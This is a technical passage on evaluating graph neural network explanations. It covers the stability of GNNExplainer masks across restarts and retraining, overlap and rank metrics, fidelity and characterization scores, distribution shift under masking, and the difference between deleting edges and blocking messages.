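Most measures compare the $k$ highest-scoring edges or features from two runs. The Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of items in either:

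$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-10 lists that share six items contain 14 different items between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Each list shares 60% of its items with the other, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.43 for that percentage.

The structural Hamming distance counts the edges that appear in only one of the two explanations. Two sets of $k$ edges that share $s$ edges have a distance of $2(k-s)$, so the distance between the same two lists is 8. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical.

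Both measures depend on how many items there were to choose from. Two random sets of five clinical features out of ten share 2.5 on average, while two random sets of five genes out of a thousand share 0.025. An overlap of two is therefore below chance for the clinical features and far above chance for the genes.

Rank correlation uses the whole ordering instead of a short list. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items with no ties, Spearman's version is

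$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. It can be misleading for modalities with many features. If, out of 1,000 genes, those ranked 1 to 10 swap places with those ranked 11 to 20, the two top-10 lists share no genes, but the rank correlation is 0.99999. If the top ten instead keep their order and the other 990 are randomly reordered, the correlation is only about 0.03, although the top-10 lists are identical. Rank correlation is more useful for a modality with few features, such as ten clinic measurements.

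### Why restarts disagree

Gradient descent moves from a random starting mask towards a nearby minimum of the loss. GNNExplainer's loss isn't convex, so some local minima can be worse than others, and the one that gradient descent reaches can depend on the starting mask.

The entropy penalty alone can make runs with different starting values end at different masks. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 for some edge, and the other terms push that edge's mask value $m$ down with a constant gradient of 0.1. The edge's loss is then $H(m)+0.1m$, which peaks at $m=0.525$ and has minima at 0 and 1. A run that starts at 0.52 ends at 0, and one that starts at 0.53 ends at 1. The second result is worse, with a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.

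Masks can also differ between runs because of ties. Keeping only the scan gives exactly the same loss as keeping only the redundant blood marker, so if one run ends with the scan and another with the marker, neither has failed.

Comparing the final losses helps separate the two causes. The analyst runs each restart until its loss stops falling. If the losses differ clearly, the runs with higher losses got stuck and can be discarded. If the losses are nearly equal but the masks differ, there are several equally good explanations, and the analyst should report them all.

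Stopping early adds a third kind of variation, because the random starting values are still visible in the masks after the default 100 steps. If the baseline is a random draw from the data, every restart should use the same draw, or the effects of the draw and the starting mask can't be separated. Fixing the random seed makes the output identical every time, but it hides the other masks the explainer could have found.

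### Five runs on the same graph

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of restarts. One example is a film review that the model labelled positive. In one run, GNNExplainer highlighted words from the reviewer's prediction that the film will win some hearts. In another, it highlighted "win academy awards", although the reviewer expects the film to win none.

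The researchers ran GNNExplainer five times per case and measured the structural Hamming distance between the runs' top edges. On Tree-Grid, the synthetic dataset with planted 3-by-3 grids, the average distance for the top six edges was 4.39. They seem to have counted both missing and extra edges, because their average for the single top edge on another dataset is 1.12, and it could not exceed 1 if a swapped edge counted only once. If so, two runs shared about 3.8 of their top six edges on average.

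Some of this disagreement is harmless. A 3-by-3 grid has 12 edges, and all 12 count as correct, so two runs can each find six correct edges and still differ. Some of the disagreement may also come from unfinished optimization, because the explainer ran for only 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

### Aligning the model's internal values

Zhao and colleagues trace the disagreement to an objective that checks only the final prediction. A subgraph can preserve the prediction for a different reason than the full graph does, or because it is so unlike the training data that the model's output is unreliable. Their remedy is to make the masked graph resemble the original inside the network too. They add a term to the loss:

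$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{v}\left\|s_v^{l}-\hat s_v^{l}\right\|^2$$

Each layer $l$ gives node $v$ an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The researchers group the embeddings from the whole dataset into about 20 clusters and use the cluster centres as anchors. The vector $s_v^l$ lists the distances from the node's embedding to the anchors in the original graph, and $\hat s_v^l$ lists them in the masked graph. For example, if a one-number embedding changes from 3 to 4 and the anchors are at 0 and 10, the distances change from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6, which adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A simpler version compares the embeddings directly.

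With anchors, the distance on Tree-Grid fell from 4.39 to 2.21. The same researchers compared four designs in a follow-up, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023). Two of the designs are new. One uses a Gaussian mixture to turn the distances into cluster membership probabilities, which gives distant anchors less influence. The other trains a small network to estimate the mutual information between the original and masked embeddings. The table gives the average distance for the top six edges over five runs. Mutag is the set of 4,337 molecules that Ying and colleagues also used.

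| Explainer | Tree-Grid | Mutag |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 4.39 | 4.78 |
| with direct alignment | 2.72 | 4.12 |
| with anchors | 2.21 | 3.95 |
| with mutual information | 2.27 | 4.37 |
| with a Gaussian mixture | 2.13 | 3.85 |

The best design halves the distance between runs on Tree-Grid but reduces it by only a fifth on Mutag, where the number of edges two runs share rises from about 3.6 to about 4.1 out of six. Real molecules seem to offer more ways to support the same prediction than a planted grid does, and patient data may offer even more.

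The analyst also has to choose the weight $\lambda$, which Zhao and colleagues tuned separately for each dataset, between 0.1 and 10. They tested its effect with PGExplainer, a related method that trains one network to produce masks for many graphs, and found that results improved and then worsened as $\lambda$ rose. They judged the results by how well the explanations recovered known edges, which an analyst with clinical data can't do.

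Alignment also changes what the mask means. The added term is smallest when nothing is masked, so it favours keeping any input that affects the embeddings, even if the prediction doesn't need it. This may help with redundant modalities. If the model stores the scan and the blood marker in separate hidden values, dropping either one changes the embeddings, so alignment favours keeping both. But if the model has already merged them into one value that is the same with either input, alignment doesn't determine which one the mask keeps.

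These experiments cover edges only. They don't show how much feature masks, or the totals for each modality, vary between restarts.

### Changing the explainer's settings

In the earlier example with three neighbours, a penalty of 0.1 per edge removed the weaker supporting neighbour and a penalty of 0.005 kept it. The analyst can check for such effects by rerunning the explanation from the same starting mask with several penalty weights, for example from a tenth of the default to ten times the default, and then varying the baseline and the number of steps in the same way.

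Measured stability also depends on how many top edges are compared. With anchors, the average distance on Tree-Grid was 0.99 for the top three edges, 0.53 for the top four and 2.21 for the top six. The top four edges were nearly the same in every run, though not always in the same order, and the fifth and sixth varied. Reporting only the top four would make the method look very stable, so it's better to give the overlap for several list lengths $k$.

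The analyst then needs a rule for deciding whether a difference exceeds the restart noise. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, use one in a method that picks subgraphs by tree search instead of learning masks. They rerun the search with different random seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset, and accept a difference between two methods only if

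$$|\bar x_a-\bar x_b| > 3\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is a method's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across seeds. On a small set of molecules, one version of their method led an older one by 0.031 on a combined score for sufficiency and necessity. That lead was below the threshold of 0.041, so they didn't count it.

The same rule works for comparing mask settings. Suppose the gate for PET scans averages 0.80 over restarts with one penalty and 0.60 with another, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04. The difference of 0.20 is just above the threshold of 0.19. With only a few restarts, the standard deviations are rough estimates, and Verma and colleagues advise treating theirs as order-of-magnitude estimates.

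### Small changes to the patient's data or graph

A useful test changes the input about as much as ordinary measurement error would. The analyst could use a second scan of the same person, move the cut-off for brain connections slightly, crop a tissue image a little differently or remove one patient from a population graph. They then explain only the versions whose predictions stay about the same.

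If the graph has gained or lost an edge, each edge that appears in both versions should start from the same value in both. Reusing the random seed doesn't guarantee this, because the software may assign the starting values to different edges.

In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to a graph that leave the prediction correct but alter the explanation. They tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, a GNN that produces its own edge mask. For molecules, changing two edges replaced well over half the explanation on average, even though all the edges in the original explanation remained in the graph. The researchers chose those two edges to disturb the explanation, so the result describes a near-worst case, not the effect of typical noise.

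Random changes, which are closer to measurement error, replaced about a third of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations of molecules. But that figure also includes any variation that a restart alone would have caused. In the Mutag test of restarts, about 40% of the top six edges differed between runs on an unchanged graph. The two studies used different models and settings, but the similar figures suggest that restart noise could account for much of the effect of random changes. An analyst should therefore also explain the unchanged graph several times.

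An explanation can change without being wrong, since a faithful explanation should include a new edge if it gives the model new evidence. The analyst can apply the old mask to the changed graph. If the mask still preserves the prediction, both explanations are sufficient, and the small change only made the explainer switch from one to the other.

Verma and colleagues build this kind of stability into the search. They create 25 altered versions of a graph, keep the ten most similar to the original, explain each, and favour a subgraph that resembles those explanations. GNNExplainer scored far lower on their stability measure, but the comparison disadvantages it because its top edges need not form a connected piece, which lowers its score, and because the measure gives more weight to explanations that already do well on their method's other goals.

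### Explaining an explanation again

Masking a graph changes the model's input, but if the selected edges contain the evidence for a prediction, explaining the masked graph should select them again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where this fails. Its results are for self-interpretable GNNs, which compute an edge mask as part of every prediction, rather than for GNNExplainer.

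The second mask differs because the first mask weakens some of the messages around each edge, and the model scores edges from the results of message passing. In datasets with known important edges, those edges' scores stayed nearly the same, while some unimportant edges' scores changed. A very strong size penalty removed this difference. In one model, accuracy fell from about 95% or more to 81% under the strongest penalty, and the important edges' scores then also changed with their surroundings.

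Tai and colleagues use the shift to correct the first mask:

$$\tilde m = \max\left(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\right)$$

$m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's first and second scores, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta=1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 gets a corrected score of 0.56, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps that score and now ranks above the first. The correction improved the ranking of the known important edges in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 3.9 percentage points, and added 4–6% to the computing time.

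An analyst could try the same check by running GNNExplainer on the masked graph. The second run would be a new optimization with its own restart noise and size penalty, so a changed score alone wouldn't show that the edge was unimportant.

Some researchers want the explainer to indicate how far to trust its output. One example is *Is Your Explanation Reliable* (Zhang, Liu, Luo and Wei, 2025), on confidence-aware explanation for GNNs, which is cited in *NICE* (2026), a paper on perturbing graphs for explanations. Restarts are still needed with a confidence score, because an explainer could give high scores to two conflicting masks.

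### Retraining the model

To test whether the explanation repeats after retraining, the developers train the same model design several times on the same data with different random seeds, and the analyst explains each model's predictions for the same patients. The comparison should include only patients for whom the models agree on the prediction. A second test can then change the training data or the design.

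In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 13 datasets with four GNN designs and five seeds. They scored features with Integrated Gradients, not GNNExplainer, averaged the scores over ten nodes from each class, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the top 20 features for every pair of seeds. The seeds changed both the train-test split and the model's starting weights, so the results can't separate the two effects.

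The overlap was below 0.5 in 47 of the 52 combinations of dataset and design. The median was about 0.2, which means that two top-20 lists share about seven features. Agreement between designs varied by dataset. On two small sets of university web pages, slightly over half of the top 20 features appeared for at least three of the four designs, but on two sets of Wikipedia pages only about 5% did.

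The highest overlap was 1.00, for a design called GIN on one of the Wikipedia datasets. With only its top 20 features, that model's accuracy was 0.20, the same as guessing among five classes. GIN also had an overlap of 0.95 on a dataset of photography products, where its accuracy with the top 20 features was 0.13, compared with 0.125 for guessing among eight classes. In both cases, the same features kept appearing in the explanations, but the model predicted little or no better than chance from them alone. The features may have repeated because most importance scores were zero and the software listed features in their stored order.

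An averaged explanation also depends on which cases are averaged. Sahoo and Mishra kept the model fixed and found overlaps of only 0.12 to 0.43 between lists from different random sets of ten nodes per class. Clinical researchers who average masks over a handful of patients should therefore repeat the average with other patients.

If the explanation changes when the model is retrained, how much that matters depends on the question. A hospital that uses one model needs an explanation of that model, so it doesn't matter that another model would have relied on other genes. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease has more reason to worry, because a gene that appears in the explanation of only one of five equally accurate models may reflect that model's random initialization.

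One response is to combine several models. Tai and colleagues describe a 2025 method that trains five self-interpretable models and treats the edges they disagree on as unreliable. It takes about 400% more computation, but it catches errors that re-explaining the explanation misses. The combined result no longer explains any single model.

### Reporting restarts for each modality

A single overlap score for all the data can hide an unstable modality. Suppose every restart puts the same six clinic measurements and four different genes in its top ten. The overall Jaccard overlap between any two restarts is 0.43, but it is 1 for the clinic measurements and 0 for the genes. A paper could reasonably discuss the clinic measurements but should not name any of the genes.

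| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| the number of restarts that kept each modality | shows whether its selection depends on the starting mask |
| the mean and range of each modality's gate value | shows how much its overall score varies |
| the overlap of top features within each modality, next to the overlap expected by chance | shows whether individual features repeat |
| how often each combination of modalities appeared | can reveal modalities that replace each other |
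| the final loss and masked prediction of every run | shows whether the runs are equally good |

Averaging masks across restarts can hide which combination of inputs each run kept. If 11 of 20 restarts keep only the scan and nine keep only the blood marker, the average gate values are 0.55 and 0.45. A reader could take those averages to mean that the model needs about half of each, although one input alone was enough in each run. The average mask may not preserve the prediction, so the analyst has to run the model on it before presenting it as an explanation.

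Five restarts are too few to establish that a modality always appears in the explanation. If all five keep it, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only 55%. If 20 out of 20 keep it, the bound is 86%. Running 20 restarts for each of 200 patients would take 4,000 optimizations, so a study with a slow model might use 20 restarts for a random sample of patients and fewer for the rest.

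### Why a stable mask can still be wrong

Restarts reveal only errors that vary from run to run. An error that affects every run in the same way leaves the overlap high. For example, a list of the most common features in each class would be the same every time it was made from the same data, even though making it doesn't involve the model.

PGExplainer is a more realistic example. Its top six edges varied less between runs than GNNExplainer's, with average distances of 1.38 on Tree-Grid and 3.42 on Mutag. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on a model with a known bias. They attached one of three motifs to one of three larger base graphs and trained a model to identify the motif. In the biased version, each motif appeared with its own type of base graph 80% of the time, so the model could rely on the base graph. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 77% when that association disappeared, which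 confirms that it relied partly on the base graph.

Without alignment, PGExplainer pointed to the motif about as strongly for the biased model as for an unbiased one, with scores of 0.75 and 0.71 for separating motif edges from the rest. With alignment, the score was 0.80 for the unbiased model and 0.27 for the biased one, which revealed the difference between them. A doctor reading the unaligned explanations would have concluded that both models worked properly.

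Distribution shift can also mislead every restart in the same way, because every run relies on the model's output for partly masked graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* addresses this by training substitute models on weighted graphs and narrowing the explanation down in stages. But if the substitute doesn't behave like the original model, the explanation will describe the substitute instead.

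A poor baseline has the same effect. In the earlier example of a tumour that has lost a gene, that gene would score exactly 0 in every restart if PyG used a separate feature mask for each node.

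## Testing an explanation by removing or keeping parts of the input

A mask that repeats across restarts may still misdescribe the model. A more direct check is to run the model twice more, once with only the explanation kept and once with the explanation removed. Two scores summarize the results. If $G$ is the full input, $S$ the explanation and $y$ the predicted class, then

$$\text{Fidelity}^- = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid S)$$

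$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus S)$$

where $G \setminus S$ is the input without the explanation. Fidelity− is close to 0 if the explanation is sufficient, and Fidelity+ is high if it is necessary. Studies usually report averages over many cases.

Suppose a patient's predicted probability is 0.90. Keeping only the explanation lowers it to 0.85, so Fidelity− is 0.05. Removing the explanation lowers it to 0.40, so Fidelity+ is 0.50.

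Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine the two into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fidelity}^-}}$$

With equal weights, the patient's score is $2 \times 0.50 \times 0.95 / (0.50 + 0.95)$, or about 0.66. The score doesn't show which test an explanation failed, so both fidelity scores should appear beside it.

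| Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | the explanation is sufficient and necessary |
| low | low | the explanation is sufficient, but other inputs can replace it |
| high | high | the prediction needs the explanation and something else, or masking disrupts the model |
| high | low | the explanation misses most of what the prediction depends on |

Redundant modalities produce the second pattern. In the earlier example, either the scan or the blood marker alone keeps the probability at 0.95. An explanation that contains only the scan has a Fidelity− of 0, a Fidelity+ of 0 and a characterization score of 0, even though the scan is sufficient.

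The scores also depend on how confident the model was. If the original probability is 0.55, Fidelity+ can't exceed 0.55, and the characterization score can't exceed 0.71 unless the explanation raises the probability. An average over patients therefore partly reflects the model's confidence.

### Different formulas under the same names

Many papers count changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, the patient above keeps the same label when only the explanation remains and gets a different one when the explanation is removed. Fidelity− is then 0, and Fidelity+ and the characterization score are both 1. If removal had lowered the probability to 0.51 instead of 0.40, the label-based characterization score would be 0, while the probability-based score would be 0.55.

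Papers also differ in which class they track. Amara and colleagues give one set of formulas for the model's prediction and another for the true label. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the true label. When the model misdiagnoses a patient, tracking its prediction tests whether the selected parts of the input support the wrong diagnosis, while tracking the true label tests whether they support the correct one.

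Some fidelity formulas take the absolute difference in probability, and others keep the sign. The choice matters for GNNExplainer because its masks often raise the probability. For the earlier patient with four neighbours, the model's probability was 0.71 on the full graph and 0.92 on the masked one. Keeping the sign gives a Fidelity− of −0.21 and a characterization score of 0.73, while taking the absolute difference gives 0.21 and 0.63.

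The names of these metrics also vary, so a paper should print its formulas. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" for how close the explanation's prediction is to the original, and "probability of sufficiency" and "probability of necessity" for the label-based versions. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+, which most papers associate with necessity. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterization score as the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, although its formula correctly uses 1 − Fidelity−. A reader who followed the description would calculate 0.09 for the patient above instead of 0.66.

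### Equal sizes and random comparisons

Fidelity does not account for an explanation's size. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a perfect Fidelity−, and removing it leaves the model with no input. Explainers need to be compared on explanations of the same size, so Amara and colleagues keep the top $k$ edges from each explanation.

The cut-off matters even for a single explainer. Amara and colleagues turn a soft mask into a hard one by setting every positive value to 1. A sigmoid never produces exactly 0, so without a cut-off, a hard mask from GNNExplainer would usually keep the entire graph. If the soft mask is tested directly, the kept graph and the graph with the explanation removed can be very similar. An edge with a value of 0.6 has a strength of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and most values are in this middle range after the default 100 steps.

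*GNNX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) measured how often explanations of different sizes preserved the predicted label. No explainer was best on every dataset. The paper recommends GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, another perturbation method, but GNNExplainer has an advantage in this test because its loss directly rewards sufficiency. Larger explanations sometimes did worse because an added edge can oppose the prediction, so plotting the scores over several sizes is better than choosing a single size.

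In the same benchmark, the top-10 edges from different GNNExplainer restarts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.18 on a set of film collaboration networks and 0.80 on a set of molecules tested against HIV. The share of labels preserved barely changed between restarts, so a good fidelity score isn't enough to identify the right explanation.

An analyst can judge whether a drop in probability is large by comparing it with the drop from removing random parts of the same size. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compared explainers with random edge scores for explanations that left out 60% or 70% of the graph. Most explainers beat the random scores, but some did worse than random on certain datasets.

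The random parts should resemble the explanation in other ways too. On synthetic graphs, Amara and colleagues got the best results from personalized PageRank, which ranks edges by how well connected they are to the target node, without running the GNN. Edges near the target are evidently likely to matter, so an explainer could beat random edges just by choosing nearby ones. A fairer comparison uses random edges that match the explanation's edges in distance from the patient and have similar weights. For features, it uses the same number from each modality as the explanation does. The same approach works for nodes, as in the node-removal test of SpaCEy, a GNN for tissue samples.

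If removing the explanation lowers the probability more than removing any of 99 matched random sets, the one-sided p-value is 0.01. If removing the explanation lowers the probability by 0.50 and removing a typical random set lowers it by 0.45, the parts in the explanation are little more important to the prediction than random ones.

### Separate tests for each modality

A single score for the whole explanation can hide a modality that contributes nothing. Suppose the explanation for the patient with a predicted probability of 0.90 contains two memory scores, three brain regions and ten genes, and removing all fifteen features lowers the probability by 0.50. The table shows how much the probability drops when only the selected features of one modality are removed, and the average drop when random features from that modality are removed instead.

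| Features removed | Drop for the selected features | Drop for matched random features |
|---|---|---|
| two memory scores | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| three brain regions | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ten genes | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The selected genes do no better than random genes, which the overall Fidelity+ of 0.50 doesn't show. A paper therefore shouldn't present them as part of the reason for the prediction.

The analyst can test sufficiency similarly, by keeping the ten genes, replacing all other genes with their baseline values and leaving the other modalities intact. If the model barely uses gene expression, any ten genes will appear sufficient, so a low Fidelity− can be misleading. To check for this, the analyst can replace all the gene expression values with their baselines and see whether the prediction changes.

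Modalities can be redundant, like the scan and the blood marker, so it also makes sense to remove them in pairs. With three modalities, there are only seven combinations to remove.

### When the masked input resembles nothing in the training data

These tests assume that the model's output is still meaningful when the input is masked. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that good test accuracy supports this assumption only for graphs like those in the training data. Their example is a molecule whose NO₂ group causes mutations. The correct explanation has only two edges, but the model was trained on complete molecules and may never have received two edges alone as input.

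This difference between training and masked inputs is a distribution shift, and it can distort either score. If the probability drops after the analyst removes an explanation, the model may have lost important evidence, or the remaining graph may be unlike the graphs it was trained on. In the second case, Fidelity+ overstates how necessary the explanation is. When the analyst keeps only the explanation, the same shift can make a sufficient explanation appear insufficient.

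A shift can also make a bad explanation look good. Suppose a model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.90 for a brain graph with no edges and average features. For a healthy patient, almost any small explanation will then have a Fidelity− near 0. Reporting the model's output for a completely masked input would reveal this problem.

*NICE* traces part of the shift to masking itself. Its researchers masked graphs according to the known correct explanations, so bad explanations couldn't be the cause, and the graphs' internal representations still moved away from the originals. The reason they propose is that multiplying messages by numbers below 1 makes them smaller. If edge $e$ has a mask value of $\rho_e$ and carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared message size, masking reduces that total in the first layer to a fraction

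$$1-\sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

If half the edges have a mask value of 0.5, the other half have 1, and all messages are equally large, the total falls to 75%. The gap grew in later layers, so deeper networks may be more vulnerable.

### Retraining the model on masked graphs

One remedy is to train a new model on masked graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *GInX-Eval* takes this approach, as does *GNNX-Bench*. Kosan and colleagues train one model on the explanations alone and another on what remains after removing them, then divide each model's test accuracy by that of the original:

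$$R^+ = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_S)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)}, \qquad R^- = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_R)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)}$$

$\Phi$ is the original model, $\Phi_S$ is trained on the explanations, and $\Phi_R$ is trained on the remaining graphs. If the explanations contained all the useful evidence, $R^+$ would be near 1 and $R^-$ would be low.

Kosan and colleagues found that $R^-$ stayed close to 1 for the explainers they tested, even after they removed the highest-ranked edges. $R^+$ generally rose with the size of the explanation but often stayed below 1. They conclude that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions.

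An $R^-$ near 1 shows that the data contain other evidence for the prediction, but the explanation of the original model can still be correct. Suppose a model uses only the scan, and an explainer correctly selects it. If a blood marker carries the same information, a new model trained without the scan will learn to use the marker, and $R^-$ will be near 1. This makes $R^-$ more useful to a biologist looking for every predictive gene than to a hospital checking one particular model.

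Retraining can also leak the answer, because an explainer selects edges for a particular class and its choice can reveal that class to the new model. When SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for connected subgraphs, picked a single edge from each molecule in one dataset, a model trained on those edges was 11% more accurate than the original. Leakage is one possible reason, but Kosan and colleagues consider the SubgraphX results unreliable because they cover few graphs.

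The number of models to train can become very large. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, evaluated 11,200 models to compare eight explainers on four datasets. They divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the others. During training, they penalized reliance on nodes outside the explanation. An explainer's score is the percentage improvement over an ordinary GNN on the test quarters, so a rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 scores 10%.

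The score is meant to measure whether an explanation identifies causes, assuming that causal patterns remain predictive when other conditions change. It doesn't measure faithfulness. If a model relies on the scanner, a new model guided by a faithful explanation will probably fail at another hospital, so the explanation would score badly even though it correctly identified the original model's flaw.

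### Removing only part of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues keep the model as it is and make smaller changes to the graph. Ideally, they would measure how much the rest of the graph reveals about the label once the explanation is known. There are too many possible graphs for this to be practical, so they use modified fidelity scores instead.

The modified Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$ instead of removing them all. The modified Fidelity− keeps the explanation and keeps each remaining edge with probability $\alpha_2$. Both scores are averaged over repeated random draws. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. At the other extreme, setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, which avoids any shift but makes every score 0. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and 50 draws.

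To compare the two versions, the researchers started with the correct explanation, removed some of its edges and added wrong ones. They then checked whether fidelity got worse as these errors increased. The table gives the rank correlation between Fidelity+ and the number of wrong or missing edges, which is ideally −1. GCN is the graph convolutional network, and GIN is a design in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages.

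| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, partial removal | GIN, ordinary | GIN, partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| Mutag | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ often did not give better explanations higher scores, whereas the partial-removal version ranked explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions gave worse explanations higher scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had generalized poorly. If so, the model may not have used the planted pattern, and the fidelity scores may not have been wrong.

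These correlations use averages over many altered explanations, so they don't show that the score is reliable for an individual patient. Small explanations are a particular problem. When an explanation has two edges and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, 81% of the draws remove neither, so only about ten of the 50 draws test the explanation.

Partial removal also tends to miss redundant evidence. Suppose an explanation contains two edges that carry the same information, and removing both would lower the probability by 0.90. Only 1% of the draws remove both, so Fidelity+ averages about 0.01. The explanation could look unimportant even though the prediction depends on it. Repeating the test at several values of $\alpha_1$ would help. This requires many extra model runs but no training.

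### Fine-tuning and noise

F-Fidelity, a 2025 method from the same research group, relies on fine-tuning, as Di Mauro and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, which usually takes much less time than starting again. But it changes the weights, so the analyst has to check that the fine-tuned model still makes the same predictions for the same reasons, which matching accuracy alone wouldn't establish.

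*NICE* replaces part of each message with noise. If $m_e$ is the message on edge $e$ and $\epsilon_e$ is a random message of the same size, the model receives

$$\sqrt{\rho_e}\,m_e+\sqrt{1-\rho_e}\,\epsilon_e$$

A $\rho_e$ of 1 leaves the message intact, and a $\rho_e$ of 0 replaces it entirely with noise. At 0.64, the model receives 0.8 times the original message plus 0.6 times the noise. The average squared size stays the same because the noise points in a random direction. Ordinary masking with a value of 0.64 would reduce the squared size to 41% of the original.

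The explainer then learns how much of each message to restore. Its loss penalizes a fall in the probability of the predicted class, variation between random draws, and restoring more than necessary. A final step uses gradients to measure how much each edge contributed as the messages changed from noise to their restored form. On eight benchmarks, the method's average recall of the known correct edges was 8.67% higher than that of the best competing explainer.

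Keeping messages at their usual size removes only one source of distribution shift. A random direction may still represent values that no real patient would have together. Each estimate also needs several runs of the model because the noise varies. The experiments involve edges in graph classification, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for gene expression or clinic measurements.

### Deleting an edge or blocking its message

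Deleting an edge and blocking its message can give different fidelity scores, just as they affect how to read a mask value. Di Mauro and colleagues call these structural deletion and message-channel suppression. Suppose a patient has three neighbours, and the network divides each message by the number of neighbours. Deleting two of the edges raises the coefficient of the remaining message from 1/3 to 1, whereas blocking the two messages leaves it at 1/3. A remaining message of 0.9 therefore contributes 0.9 after deletion but 0.3 after blocking.

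In a network that sums weighted messages, the first-layer difference for node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\left[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\right]\psi_{uv}$$

where $E$ is the original set of edges, $U$ the removed edges, $c_{uv}$ the coefficient and $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$. The removed edges don't appear in the sum. The whole difference comes from the neighbours that remain.

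Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the final readout uses only the node values. First, adding a message of zero must leave the combined message unchanged. Second, the coefficients of the remaining edges must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. Networks that average messages fail the first, while GCN and the attention network GATv2 fail the second. A network that fails a condition can still give identical outputs in particular cases.

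An explainer also has to remove or weaken edges while it builds an explanation, so the choice of how to do this arises in both building and testing. PyG's GNNExplainer blocks messages. If the analyst tests its mask by deleting edges instead, the test measures something different from what the explainer optimized.

To see how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues used nine graph classification datasets and three architectures, GIN, GCN and GATv2. For each dataset and architecture, they trained 40 models, with two to five layers and ten random seeds. They used Integrated Gradients to rank edges once for deletion and once for blocking, then tested each ranking with both methods. They removed up to half the edges, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotted the drop in the predicted class's logit. The score is the area under this curve.

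Let $F_{SM}$ be the score of a ranking built for structural deletion and tested by blocking messages, with the other three scores labelled in the same way. The comparisons are

$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS}, \qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM}, \qquad D=C_S+C_M$$

If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking outperforms the other on the test that matches it. A positive interaction $D$ means only that the ranking built for deletion does relatively better when the test also uses deletion. The table gives four of the results.

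| Dataset and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2. The exception was BA-2Motifs with GCN, where the 95% interval for $D$ included zero. Each ranking did best on its matching test in nine of these combinations. In the nine GIN combinations, the two kinds of removal changed the logit by the same amount to within 0.00001, as expected from the proof.

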